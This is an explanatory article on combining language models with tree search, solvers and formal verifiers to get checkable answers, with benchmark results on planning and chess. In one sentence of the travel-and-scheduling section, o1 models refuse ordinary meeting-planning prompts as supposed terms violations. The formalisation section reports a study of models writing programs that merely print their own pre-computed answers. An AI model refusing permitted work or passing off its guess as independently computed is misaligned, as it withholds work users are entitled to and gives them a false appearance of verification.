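# Pairing language models with search, exact solvers and formal verifiers to get checkable answers

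## What a checkable answer is, and what each tool contributes

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in fluent prose, code or mathematics, but nothing in the way they produce an answer guarantees that it is correct. One remedy is to pair the model with a second program that follows exact rules. This can be a search procedure that explores moves in a game, a solver for equations and constraints, or a checker for formal proofs. The model handles ordinary language, which the exact program cannot read, and the exact program handles the steps where a single error would make the result wrong. Depending on the program, the user gets a better answer, or one that others can check without trusting the model.

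The current form of this idea dates from 2022 and 2023. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had a model write a short Python program for each school arithmetic problem and used the Python interpreter to do the calculations. This solved 72.0% of a standard problem set, against 65.6% when the same model reasoned in prose. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, had a model write out planning problems and used a classical planner (a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal) to solve them.

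### Why a fluent answer can break a stated rule

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

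The first and longest stage of training adjusts the model so that this product is high for the texts in a very large collection. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that no term in that objective refers to the world. A high probability therefore means that a sentence is typical, and a typical sentence can be false. Later training can reward right answers, but it often rewards guessing too. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam where bluffing raises the score. They asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

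A different problem arises when a rule ties many steps together. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a stack of five blocks to rearrange, under the rule that no block may carry more than one other. The model's plan put block 3 on block 5 in its second step, then put block 2 on block 5 as well in its fourth, which broke the rule. Putting block 2 on the table instead would have made the plan legal. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which small local mistakes add up to an invalid whole although every step looks reasonable by itself.

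Newer models do better on five-block problems but still fail on larger ones. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, tested three models on block problems of growing size, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which both reason at length before answering. By 30 blocks, no more than 20% of any model's plans were correct. None of the three is among the strongest models of late 2026, which can probably solve larger problems.

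### Verifiers, solvers and certificates

A *verifier* is a program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer against stated rules. A *solver* takes a precisely stated problem and either finds an answer or shows that none exists. Suppose a host has forty guests, two tables, and a list of pairs who must not sit together. A verifier would check a finished seating plan against the list and reject it if any of those pairs shared a table. A solver would use the list to produce a seating plan, or show that two tables aren't enough.

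A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer, so the friend never approves a plan with a feud at either table. It is *complete* if it never rejects a right answer, so the friend never sends back a plan that would have worked. Either property is easy to get alone, since a friend who rejects every plan is sound and one who accepts every plan is complete. When designers have to give something up, they usually give up completeness, because wrongly rejecting an answer wastes some work, while wrongly accepting one defeats the purpose of checking. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) makes this choice explicitly for a set of proof checkers.

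"Sound" and "complete" mean something slightly different for a solver. A sound solver reports only what is true of the problem it received, so it never gives the host a plan with a feud in it and never reports that no plan exists when one does. A complete solver finds an answer whenever one exists, given enough time. In practice, a time limit can prevent this. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a complete solver for travel plans but stops it after 30 minutes per request, so the solver can fail to find a trip that exists.

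A *certificate* is extra output that lets someone confirm an answer by a simple check, without trusting whoever produced it. If the planner reports only that two tables are not enough, the host may wonder how hard the planner tried. If the planner adds that Ann is feuding with Bob, Bob with Cy, and Cy with Ann, the host can see that any two-table plan puts two of those three together. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the mathematical version of this example. Guests can be split into two groups with no feuds inside either group unless the feuds include a closed ring with an odd number of feuds, and such a ring proves that no split exists. The host only needs to see that this ring rules out two tables, and does not need to know how the planner found it or that every impossible guest list contains one. A program that issues certificates can also be tested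 on every input, including the many for which nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

All of this assumes we already have the list. *Formalisation* translates a request in ordinary language into variables, constraints, code or logic. Here, it turns "please keep the family from fighting" into a list of pairs of names. A formalisation is *faithful* if it says what the person meant. If the host had an uncle in mind but didn't name him, and the list leaves him out, the seating plan can pass the check and the family can still fight. For software, the equivalent of the list is a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, written in a language a verifier can process.

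### A better answer and a checkable one

Tree search explores possible continuations of a position and focuses on the promising ones. More exploration usually produces a better move, but it usually doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe that the move is the best one. Anyone who doubts it can only search again or wait for the game to end. Very small games such as noughts and crosses are an exception, because a search can cover every line of play and so prove its result.

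The gap also appears in planning. Liu and colleagues also tried Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model itself lists possible next steps and scores the partial plans. GPT-4 ranked the partial plans reasonably well, but often failed to recognise whether a plan had reached the goal. As Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, any guarantee in such a scheme has to come from a sound verifier outside the model. For the arithmetic puzzle originally used to demonstrate Tree of Thoughts, that verifier is a few lines of arithmetic.

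Solvers also search, often through enormous numbers of possibilities, but they differ in what they can return. When a solver finds that a set of constraints can all hold, it returns values for the variables, and anyone can check those values against the constraints. An answer of "impossible" or "optimal" can't be checked this way, as Philipp notes, and requires a certificate.

SAT solvers decide whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold. Philipp explains a certificate format for these solvers using four constraints in symbols, which can be restated as demands on a holiday: it must include Rome or Paris, it can't include Paris without Rome, it can't include Rome without Paris, and it can't include both. No trip meets all four. If the trip leaves out Rome, the first demand forces Paris, which breaks the second. If it includes Rome, the third demand forces Paris, which breaks the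 fourth. The certificate lists each deduction and names the constraints to consult, in order, so the checking program never has to search and can stay small. The main tracks of the annual SAT competition have required such proofs for several years, according to *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025).

Optimal answers can have equally short certificates. A market stall earns 3 euros on a cake and 2 on a loaf, and can bake at most four items, of which at most two are cakes. A solver proposes two cakes and two loaves, for 10 euros. To see that nothing earns more, double the first limit and add the second:

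2 × (cakes + loaves ≤ 4) plus (cakes ≤ 2) gives 3 × cakes + 2 × loaves ≤ 10

The left side is the stall's income. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate, and a reader can check them by hand in a minute. This method is linear programming duality, which McConnell and colleagues list among the general techniques for building programs that certify their own output.

So search mostly improves the quality of an answer, while solvers and verifiers can also give reasons to believe it. Those reasons apply only to the problem as formalised. If the traveller would have been happy to see both cities but the model wrote "not both", the proof of impossibility is valid but useless. Such mistakes are common. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found many formalisations that ran without errors but encoded the wrong constraint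 or goal.

### What the model does in the pairing

The simplest way to use a model is to have it propose complete answers, which a verifier then accepts or rejects. Kambhampati and colleagues built their LLM-Modulo framework on this arrangement. If the verifier is sound, every answer it accepts is correct, however unreliable the model is. But the system can return only answers that the model proposes, so whether it returns one at all depends on the model.

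A model can also guide a search by suggesting which moves to try first or estimating how good a position is. Its errors mostly make the search waste time on poor lines of play or overlook good ones, but the rules of the game still determine which moves are legal and who has won.

A language model can also translate the request into a formal problem and leave the answer to a solver. On the block problems where direct planning collapsed, Jiang and colleagues also had the models write each problem in PDDL, the standard input language of classical planners, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% accuracy up to 100 blocks. That figure measures only translation, because the planner ran out of time on the larger problems and the researchers counted a plan as correct whenever the model's file matched the reference file. Translation can also fail when a short description requires a very long file. One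 sentence about 10,000 numbered blocks, with all the even-numbered ones in a single stack, becomes tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. In a sandwich-serving problem described just as briefly, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 80% of the cases with 300 children, and no model succeeded on the cases with 1,000. Jiang and colleagues get round this by having the model write a short program that generates the long file.

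A model asked to translate a problem into a program may instead solve it and write its own answer into the program. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 cases in which a reasoning model had to write a program that would find the answer. In 85% of them, the model had already started solving the problem in its notes. Most of the programs still computed the answer independently, but 9% of those that ran reused some or all of the model's own answer, and 47 only printed it. A program that only prints the model's answer adds no guarantee, and a test that looks only at outputs cannot catch it when the answer is right. When the model's own answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it gave the correct one, whereas 32% of the 84 that searched independently did. Hiding the problem's numbers and names behind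 placeholders until the program ran removed 97% of the solving in the notes without reducing accuracy.

More ambitiously, the model can write the rules themselves, either as a simulator that encodes how a game or an environment works or as the specification a verifier will check a program against. Liu and colleagues instead had a human expert describe the available actions and left only the particular problem to the model. Having the model write the rules saves the expert's work, but answers are then checked against the model's interpretation of the task. If that interpretation is wrong, an answer can pass every check and still not do what was intended.

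Finally, a model can use error messages to repair its work. This helps while the solver rejects the code for faults such as a misspelt name or a missing declaration, but not once the code runs, because a wrong program that runs produces no error message. Asking a model to review its own formalisation is unreliable. In experiments by Vaccarino and colleagues, such reviews broke 11.8% of the formalisations that had been correct. The figure fell to 1.3% when they replaced the reviewer with fixed checks, such as whether the number of objects in the file matches the number in the text, and kept a rewrite only if it reduced the number of detected faults. Passing these checks does not show that a formalisation is faithful to the text.

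### The tools side by side

An SMT solver (third row of the table) decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of those constraints that cannot all hold at once, like the three feuds among Ann, Bob and Cy.

| Tool | Suitable question | What the model supplies | What comes out | What a third party can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
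| Tree search | Which move or step should come next? | Candidate moves, estimates of positions, or the rules as code | A move, usually better than the model's first choice | That the move is legal; rarely that it is the best |
| Linear programming | What is the largest or smallest total within these limits? | Variables, limits and the total to optimise | A best choice, or a finding that the limits conflict | That the choice respects the limits and, using the multipliers, that nothing beats it |
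| SMT solving | Can all these conditions hold at once? | The conditions, as code or logic | Values that fit, or "unsatisfiable", often with an unsatisfiable core | The values, by substitution; impossibility, through a certificate |
| Program verification | Does this code meet its specification on every input? | Code, hints for the proof, sometimes the specification | Acceptance, or a condition that the verifier could not establish | The verdict, by running the verifier again; the specification, by reading it |
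| Proof checking | Does this statement follow from the axioms? | A formal statement and its proof | Acceptance, or the step that fails | Every step, by running the kernel again; the statement, by reading it |

The tools in the last two rows require different amounts of trust. Isabelle, like Lean, is a proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so only the kernel has to be correct. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, translates the code and its specification into a series of queries for the SMT solver Z3. It accepts the code if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning that no input breaks the specification. Anyone who accepts this result therefore relies on both Z3 and Verus's translator, which are large programs that change often.

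Philipp found soundness errors in five solvers, including Z3, and in three proof checkers. In response, he extended Z3 to write a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer, and had AI agents build checkers for those certificates, with machine-checked proofs that the checkers are sound. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 of the solver's answers that Verus had relied on across 20 software packages. Humans reviewed only the specifications, not the agents' code or proofs.

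## Proposing answers and letting a verifier reject the wrong ones

In LLM-Modulo, a framework from Kambhampati and colleagues, a language model proposes an answer and a verifier checks it. Each time the verifier finds errors, a controlling program adds them to the prompt and asks the model again. Researchers have tested the framework mostly on travel planning, scheduling and puzzles.

### How the loop runs

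TravelPlanner, a benchmark of simulated trip requests, includes one from a traveller who wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, handled such requests as follows:

1. The program sends the model the request, the available flights, hotels and restaurants, the required format and a few examples.
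2. The model writes an itinerary, then converts it into a structured file with fields for each day's transport, meals, sights and lodging.
3. One verifier checks that the file is complete and readable. Others check the budget, room type, cuisine and transport, along with common-sense rules such as varying the restaurants.
4. If any verifier finds a fault, the program adds all the error messages to the original prompt and asks for a new plan.
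5. The loop ends when every verifier accepts the plan, or after ten rounds.

The guarantee covers only what the verifiers test. With the format verifier alone, 1.1% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's final plans met all of the benchmark's requirements, compared with 5% when all the verifiers were used. The verifiers check the structured file, not the original itinerary. If the conversion changes a flight, the file can pass even though the itinerary would have failed, so the traveller should book from the file.

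Kambhampati and colleagues separate hard constraints, such as a budget, from soft ones, such as style. A language model may judge style, but only sound verifiers may judge the hard constraints. People help describe the domain once and fill in missing details in each request, but they take no part in the loop of proposing and checking answers. Prompting the model repeatedly would take too much of their time, and a person who knows the answer can steer the model towards it without noticing. The researchers compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

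Where a solver exists, using it usually takes less computation. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran a classical planner on 600 block-stacking problems, and it solved them all, averaging 0.12 seconds each. The propose-and-verify loop is more useful when no solver exists for the whole task but separate programs can check its parts, because a new requirement can then be handled by adding a verifier.

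### Can a model check its own plans?

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can neither plan nor verify plans, which would rule out using the model as its own verifier. A model spends about the same time on each token however hard the question is, so they concluded that it cannot be searching for a plan and must be recalling something similar from its training text. To support this, they replaced the words in block-stacking problems with misleading ones but kept the underlying rules. The change makes no difference to a classical planner, but GPT-4's success rate fell from 34.3% to 4.3%.

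Many researchers still expected models to improve by criticising their own work, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues replied that this holds for a procedure that actually carries out the check. A model that recalls plausible plans may also recall plausible criticisms, especially if its training text contains few examples of corrections.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains. The Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. Graph colouring, which is like the seating problem with more tables, requires that no two linked points share a colour. The other two domains were block stacking and the version with misleading words. The loops with feedback ran for up to 15 rounds.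 For the last column, the researchers repeated the original question without feedback, up to 25 times, until a sound verifier accepted an answer.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier, pass or fail only | Sound verifier, first error named | Same question, up to 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 44% |
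| Block stacking | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 72% |
| Block stacking, misleading words | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 14% |

Self-checking made three of the four results worse, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings. A loop with such a verifier discards correct answers and often ends on a wrong one. In block stacking, where self-checking did help, GPT-4 still accepted 64 of 345 wrong plans (about 19%).

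Later models weakened the claim that language models can't plan. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the 600 block problems in Valmeekam and colleagues' tests, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It also took about twice as long on the misleadingly worded problems, so the argument that models can't plan because they spend a fixed time on each token doesn't apply to it in the same way. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps.

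Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave the most direct reply on self-checking in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro criticise its own plans for stacking three to five blocks. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when five separate critiques voted on each plan. The same loop reached 91.5% with a sound verifier in place of self-critique.

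Much of the gain came from instructing the model, for each action, to look up the required conditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. On problems with up to seven blocks, this raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Instructing it only to assess the plan step by step raised accuracy from 56.1% to 57.5%. So a model can check plans fairly well if it follows the procedure a verifier would. The 89.3% result did rely on some outside help, because it used eight worked critiques whose verdicts the researchers had checked with a plan validator.

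These results refute the broad claim that models can't improve by self-criticism, but self-criticism still doesn't guarantee a correct plan. Most of the remaining errors were wrong plans that Gemini had accepted. About one in ten of the returned plans was wrong, with no sign of which ones. With a sound verifier, the loop failed on nearly as many problems, but users would know about each failure. Bohnet and colleagues answer that most planning tasks of interest have no perfect verifier. That is a fair point about planning holidays and meetings described in ordinary language, but their main experiments used problems in a formal planning language, for which plan validators already exist.

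### Results on travel and scheduling

The fullest tests of LLM-Modulo use TravelPlanner and Natural Plan, whose three tasks are planning a trip through several cities, arranging meetings and finding a free slot in people's calendars. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) ran three models on all four tasks for up to ten rounds, using the benchmarks' own code as the verifiers. They set the temperature to 0, so the software picked the most probable token each time. At this setting, a model tends to give the same answer to the same prompt, so getting a different plan depends on the verifiers' error messages.

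When a benchmark's own rules are the verifiers, any plan that passes all of them counts as correct. The percentages therefore measure how often the model can produce a valid plan, but not whether the rules capture what a traveller wants.

In the table below, the two GPT rows for TravelPlanner come from Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, and the other rows come from Valmeekam and colleagues. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is current.

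| Task | Model | One answer | With verifiers | Maximum rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, 180 requests | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 5% | 10 |
| TravelPlanner | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% | 10 |
| TravelPlanner | o1-mini | 1.7% | 41.1% | 10 |
| TravelPlanner | o1-preview | 10% | 65% | 10 |
| Trips through ten cities, 200 requests | o1-mini | 1% | 3.5% | 4 |
| Trips through ten cities | o1-preview | 4% | 15.5% | 4 |
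| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o-mini | not given | 97% | 50 |

For meeting planning, Valmeekam and colleagues have no o1 results, because both models refused the prompts as possible violations of OpenAI's terms.

Many of the plans behind GPT-4-Turbo's low score were near misses. Its final plans met 89.2% of the individual common-sense requirements and 62.1% of the hard ones, but only 20.6% of the plans met them all. A trip with a single closed loop of flights and good restaurants still fails if the hotel bill is slightly too high.

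Better proposals helped more than the loop alone could, but they were expensive. Running o1-preview on the 180 TravelPlanner requests cost $68 for single answers and $432 with the loop, or about $3.70 per valid plan. The researchers stopped the ten-city trips after four rounds because the bill had reached $535. On calendar tasks, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini reached 97% with many tries for $2.48, while the stronger o1-mini scored 94% with a single try for $2.70.

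Hao and colleagues reached 93.9% on TravelPlanner by having a model translate each request for an SMT solver, which then did the planning.

### Why more tries cannot make up for a weak verifier

Many verifiers are not sound, and the harm they do depends on how often the model is right in the first place. Suppose that each try is right with probability p, that the verifier accepts every right answer, and that its false acceptance rate is f. A try then produces an accepted right answer with probability p and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p) × f. In all other cases the verifier rejects the answer and the model tries again. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore:

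p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.10, about 92% of accepted answers are correct if f is 0.01, but only 69% if f is 0.05. Wrong answers outnumber right ones by nine to one here, so even when the verifier rejects 95% of them, the rest make up nearly a third of the answers it accepts.

The number of tries does not appear in the formula. It affects only the chance that the verifier accepts something within k tries:

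1 − ((1 − p) × (1 − f))ᵏ

Consider a system that returns the first answer its verifier accepts. If each try has a probability p = 0.10 of being right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts wrong ones with probability f = 0.05, then with up to ten tries the system returns a right answer about 55% of the time and a wrong one about 25% of the time. With up to fifty tries, almost every request gets an answer, but 31% of those answers are wrong.

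A perfect verifier rejects every wrong answer, but the loop can still end without a correct one. If each try has probability p = 0.10 of being correct, ten tries all fail about 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. An empty result also doesn't show that the task is impossible. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible block problems, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. A sound verifier would reject all 54 plans, but the loop would then keep requesting new plans until its budget ran out.

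Whether to run the loop depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer has a value of 1 and a wrong one has a value of −c. If p is the chance that a proposed answer is right and f is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one, an accepted answer has a positive value on average only when c is below p / ((1 − p) × f). For p = 0.10 and f = 0.05, the limit is about 2.2, so if an undetected error does five times as much harm as a right answer does good, it is better not to run the loop.

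This assumes that the tries are independent and that p is the same for every problem. The second assumption failed badly in Stechly and colleagues' experiments, where GPT-4 coloured 16% of the graphs correctly in one answer. If it had had a 16% chance on every graph, 15 tries would have solved about 93% of them, but they solved only 40%. The model solved some graphs easily and almost never solved others. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found similar unevenness in mathematics, where correct answers to many problems appeared among 10,000 samples, but only rarely.

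Feedback also makes the tries depend on each other, because each new prompt contains earlier failures. Seeing these failures can help the model or lead it to repeat the same mistake. On TravelPlanner, o1-preview rose from 10% to 65% in ten rounds, which is what the formula predicts for a perfect verifier. The match is probably a coincidence in which useful error messages made up for unusually hard requests. For GPT-4-Turbo, the formula predicts about 37%, but the model reached 20.6%.

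Uneven difficulty also makes the accepted answers less reliable as the number of tries grows. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* by generating 200 programs for each of a set of short programming tasks. They used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of tests to find wrong programs that had passed. One task was to pick the positive numbers out of a list. One solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, and the ordinary tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

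The model solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so later tries went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computing was free.

Programs that passed the tests were also more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate in a single unchecked try, and no number of extra tries can close such a gap. People wrote these tests for a benchmark, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open how the results would change with tests written by a model.

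### How much the verifier should report

A verifier can return only "wrong", name the first error, or list every error. It can also suggest a correction, which Kambhampati and colleagues call constructive feedback. In Stechly and colleagues' experiments, how much detail the feedback gave made little difference in three domains, and repeating the question often worked just as well. But in block stacking, naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, and listing every error raised it to 83%.

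Studies from 2026 mostly find some benefit from more detailed verifier feedback, but the size of the benefit varies widely. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had three rounds to produce graphs that met stated constraints. Pass-or-fail results gave 75% of the total improvement over retrying without a verifier, and more detailed messages added the rest. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern for database queries. Marking a whole query right or wrong gave accuracies of 61.0% and 90.7% on two benchmarks, and more specific feedback raised them to 64.7% and 92.5%. Pointing to the exact faulty part of the query helped further, but increased the average number of rounds from 2.3 to 3.1.

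The largest effect comes from a small study of text adventure games. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, gave two small models up to four attempts at each of 50 games. In one game, a model's plan to go east, open a chest and take a spork failed because the chest was already open. The verifier identified the faulty command and listed the commands the game would accept at that point, including one for taking the spork from the chest. The model used that command in its next plan and won.

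With only a general error message, the two models won 28% and 16% of the games. Naming the faulty command raised these rates to 36% and 18%, and also listing the allowed commands raised them to 72% and 58%. Whether the information came as prose or as labelled fields made little difference. On a subset of 15 games, neither model won more games with eight attempts than with four when it received only the general message.

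These findings are consistent with each other if detail helps mainly when it narrows down the next attempt. A list of allowed commands does this directly, and in a game that takes two steps to win, it nearly gives away the answer. In block stacking, the model can use the first faulty action to see which part of its plan it can keep. In graph colouring, the model can't work out which point to change just from learning that two linked points are both red, and changing either may cause a clash elsewhere. Models may also fail to use good advice. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that they struggled to fully incorporate outside feedback, in experiments that included comments from a stronger model with access to the correct answer.

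Detailed feedback cannot help once a verifier has accepted a wrong answer. Ray and Goyal also tried 15 programming tasks in which the verifier ran a single test. The larger model's first program passed that test every time, so the model was never prompted for a correction, even though one of the 15 programs was wrong.

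## Using a language model to guide Monte Carlo tree search in board games

A program can quickly check whether a chess move is legal, but not whether it is good. That depends on the opponent's reply, the answer to that reply and so on, so a player has to look ahead. The possible continuations form a *game tree*, with the current position at the root and a branch for every legal move. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 ways to play the next two moves by each side. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom named in 2006, examines a small part of this tree and uses the results so far to choose where to search next. A language model can guide the search by suggesting promising moves and estimating who is winning.

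### The four steps

The program builds its tree one position at a time. Each round, called a simulation, has four steps:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest selection score (explained below). It repeats this at each position until it reaches one it has not examined yet.
2. **Expand.** It adds that position and its legal moves to the tree.
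3. **Evaluate.** It estimates each player's chance of winning from there.
4. **Back up.** It goes back along the path to the root, adding one visit to each move on the way and including the new estimate in that move's average. A 0.7 chance for White counts as 0.3 in the averages for Black's moves.

After a set number of simulations, the program usually plays the move with the most visits, because the search keeps returning to a move only if its results stay good. The average score is less reliable, since a move visited only once can have a high average by luck.

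*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes the classical version of Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program has an exact model of the rules. To evaluate a position, the program plays several games from it to the end, often with random moves, and averages the results. A trained network can replace those games by estimating the position's value directly.

### Choosing which move to explore

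The selection score has to balance moves that look good so far against moves that the program has barely tried. A common formula is:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average estimate for the move so far, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, for the player whose turn it is.
- P is the *prior*, the probability that the model gives the move before any search.
- n is the number of visits to this move.
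- N is the number of visits to all moves from this position.
- c is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the program has made 10 visits, divided among three moves:

| Move | Q | P | n | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 7 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

For A, the exploration term is 1.5 × 0.6 × √10 / 8, or about 0.36. A's prior is twice as high as B's, but the program explores B next because B has done slightly better in far fewer visits.

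Suppose this visit to B returns an estimate of only 0.20. B's average falls to 0.43, its visits rise to 3, and its score drops to 0.81. A's score rises slightly to 0.87 because N has grown, so the program goes back to A.

The prior matters most for moves the program has never tried. If such moves start with Q = 0, one with a prior of 0.01 scores 0.015 × √N, which reaches 0.5 only after about 1,100 visits. A low prior therefore delays a move without excluding it, but a search that stops after 500 simulations in effect excludes it.

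### A model that supplies moves, positions and values

Most programs of this kind use a separate rules engine to list the legal moves and update the board. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2025) had the language model do this too. Their multi-action-value model (MAV), built at Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Google's Gemini models. They trained it only on games written as text, so it can't hold a conversation, and its results don't show how well a general-purpose chatbot would play.

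The chess data contained 3.1 billion positions and 54.3 billion move values from Stockfish, a leading chess engine. The researchers converted Stockfish's evaluations into winning chances, with a one-pawn lead counting as about a 59% chance. They divided this scale into 64 bands, each with its own token. Given a position and a move, MAV writes out the new position, lists the legal moves there and gives a value for each, all in one response.

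For each move, MAV produces a probability for every band. Using the average over all the bands worked better than using the most probable one. In a nearly level position, a draw may be the most likely result of many different moves, and only the average shows which of them have better winning chances.

The researchers listed the moves in random order when training MAV. With a fixed order, a model that skipped a move could not go back and add it, and might copy values from the moves before it. The researchers also trained MAV to name the move that the engine would choose, because many moves in an already won position have a value close to 100%, and a player who picks among them may never finish the game.

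#### From values to priors

MAV doesn't produce priors directly, so the search program calculates them from its values. It takes the five highest-valued moves, shares 95% of the probability among them with a formula that favours higher values, and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over all L legal moves. For one of the top five, the prior is:

P(a) = 0.95 × exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ) + 0.05 / L

Here Q is MAV's value for a move, and the sum runs over the top five moves. The temperature τ controls how strongly the formula favours the best move. Schultz and colleagues set it at 0.1 and adjusted it as the game went on. If a position had only three legal moves, with values 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40, their priors would be about 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13.

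A move outside the top five gets only 0.05 / L, or about 0.0017 when there are 30 legal moves. With c = 1.5 and untried moves starting at Q = 0, its score would take about 40,000 visits to reach 0.5, but the experiments used at most 2,000 simulations. On those assumptions, the search compares the model's five top-ranked moves in each position and almost never looks at the others, so it would probably miss a very strong move that MAV ranked sixth.

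#### Malformed and mistaken output

To examine a new position, the search program sends MAV the previous position and a move. A small parser reads MAV's response. If the response breaks the required format, the program gives the new position a value of minus infinity, so the search avoids it from then on. Otherwise, the program backs up the highest value among the new position's moves as its estimate.

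The parser can catch only formatting errors, though Schultz and colleagues say this check makes the search robust to hallucinations. If MAV writes a correctly formatted board with a knight on the wrong square, the parser accepts it and the search continues from a position the game could never have reached.

Such errors were rare. The researchers tested MAV on positions from online chess puzzles and on randomly generated boards unlike anything in normal play:

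| Test | Puzzle positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|
| The move MAV chose was legal | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Moves on MAV's list that were legal | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Legal moves that MAV's list included | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| The next position was correct | 100.0% | 99.6% |

At the error rate for random boards, a search that examined 2,000 new positions would include about eight wrong ones. These errors would probably rarely change the final choice, which depends on averages over many lines of play, but the search would not detect them.

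A high rate of legal moves also shows little about how well a model plays. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes an earlier model with 50 million parameters that learned only from game transcripts. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time but played at a rating of only about 1,300, far below MAV. With 99.8% legal moves and independent errors, the model would make at least one illegal move in about 8% of games in which it makes 40 moves.

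### How much stronger search makes the model

Schultz and colleagues measured strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. The chess column below uses an estimate of the standard scale for chess engines. The other two games each have their own scale, where zero is the rating of a basic MCTS program that used random playouts and no model.

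| Simulations per move | Chess | Connect Four | Hex | Average seconds per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | 98 | 713 | not given |
| 100 | 2988 | 342 | 884 | 40 |
| 250 | 3088 | 428 | 1002 | 114 |
| 500 | 3131 | 445 | 1048 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 499 | not tested | 378 |
| 2,000 | 3209 | not tested | not tested | 729 |

The researchers warn against taking the chess ratings for the searching versions literally. They set the scale using Stockfish's published ratings in blitz, a fast form of chess, but MAV with search is too slow to play blitz. With 2,000 simulations, each search took about 12 minutes, while Stockfish had two seconds per move. Stockfish at full strength was still well ahead, with a rating of 3474.

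The comparison between versions of MAV doesn't depend on that scale. In the researchers' own tournament, MAV with 2,000 simulations was rated 340 points above the version without search, so it would be expected to score about 88% against that version.

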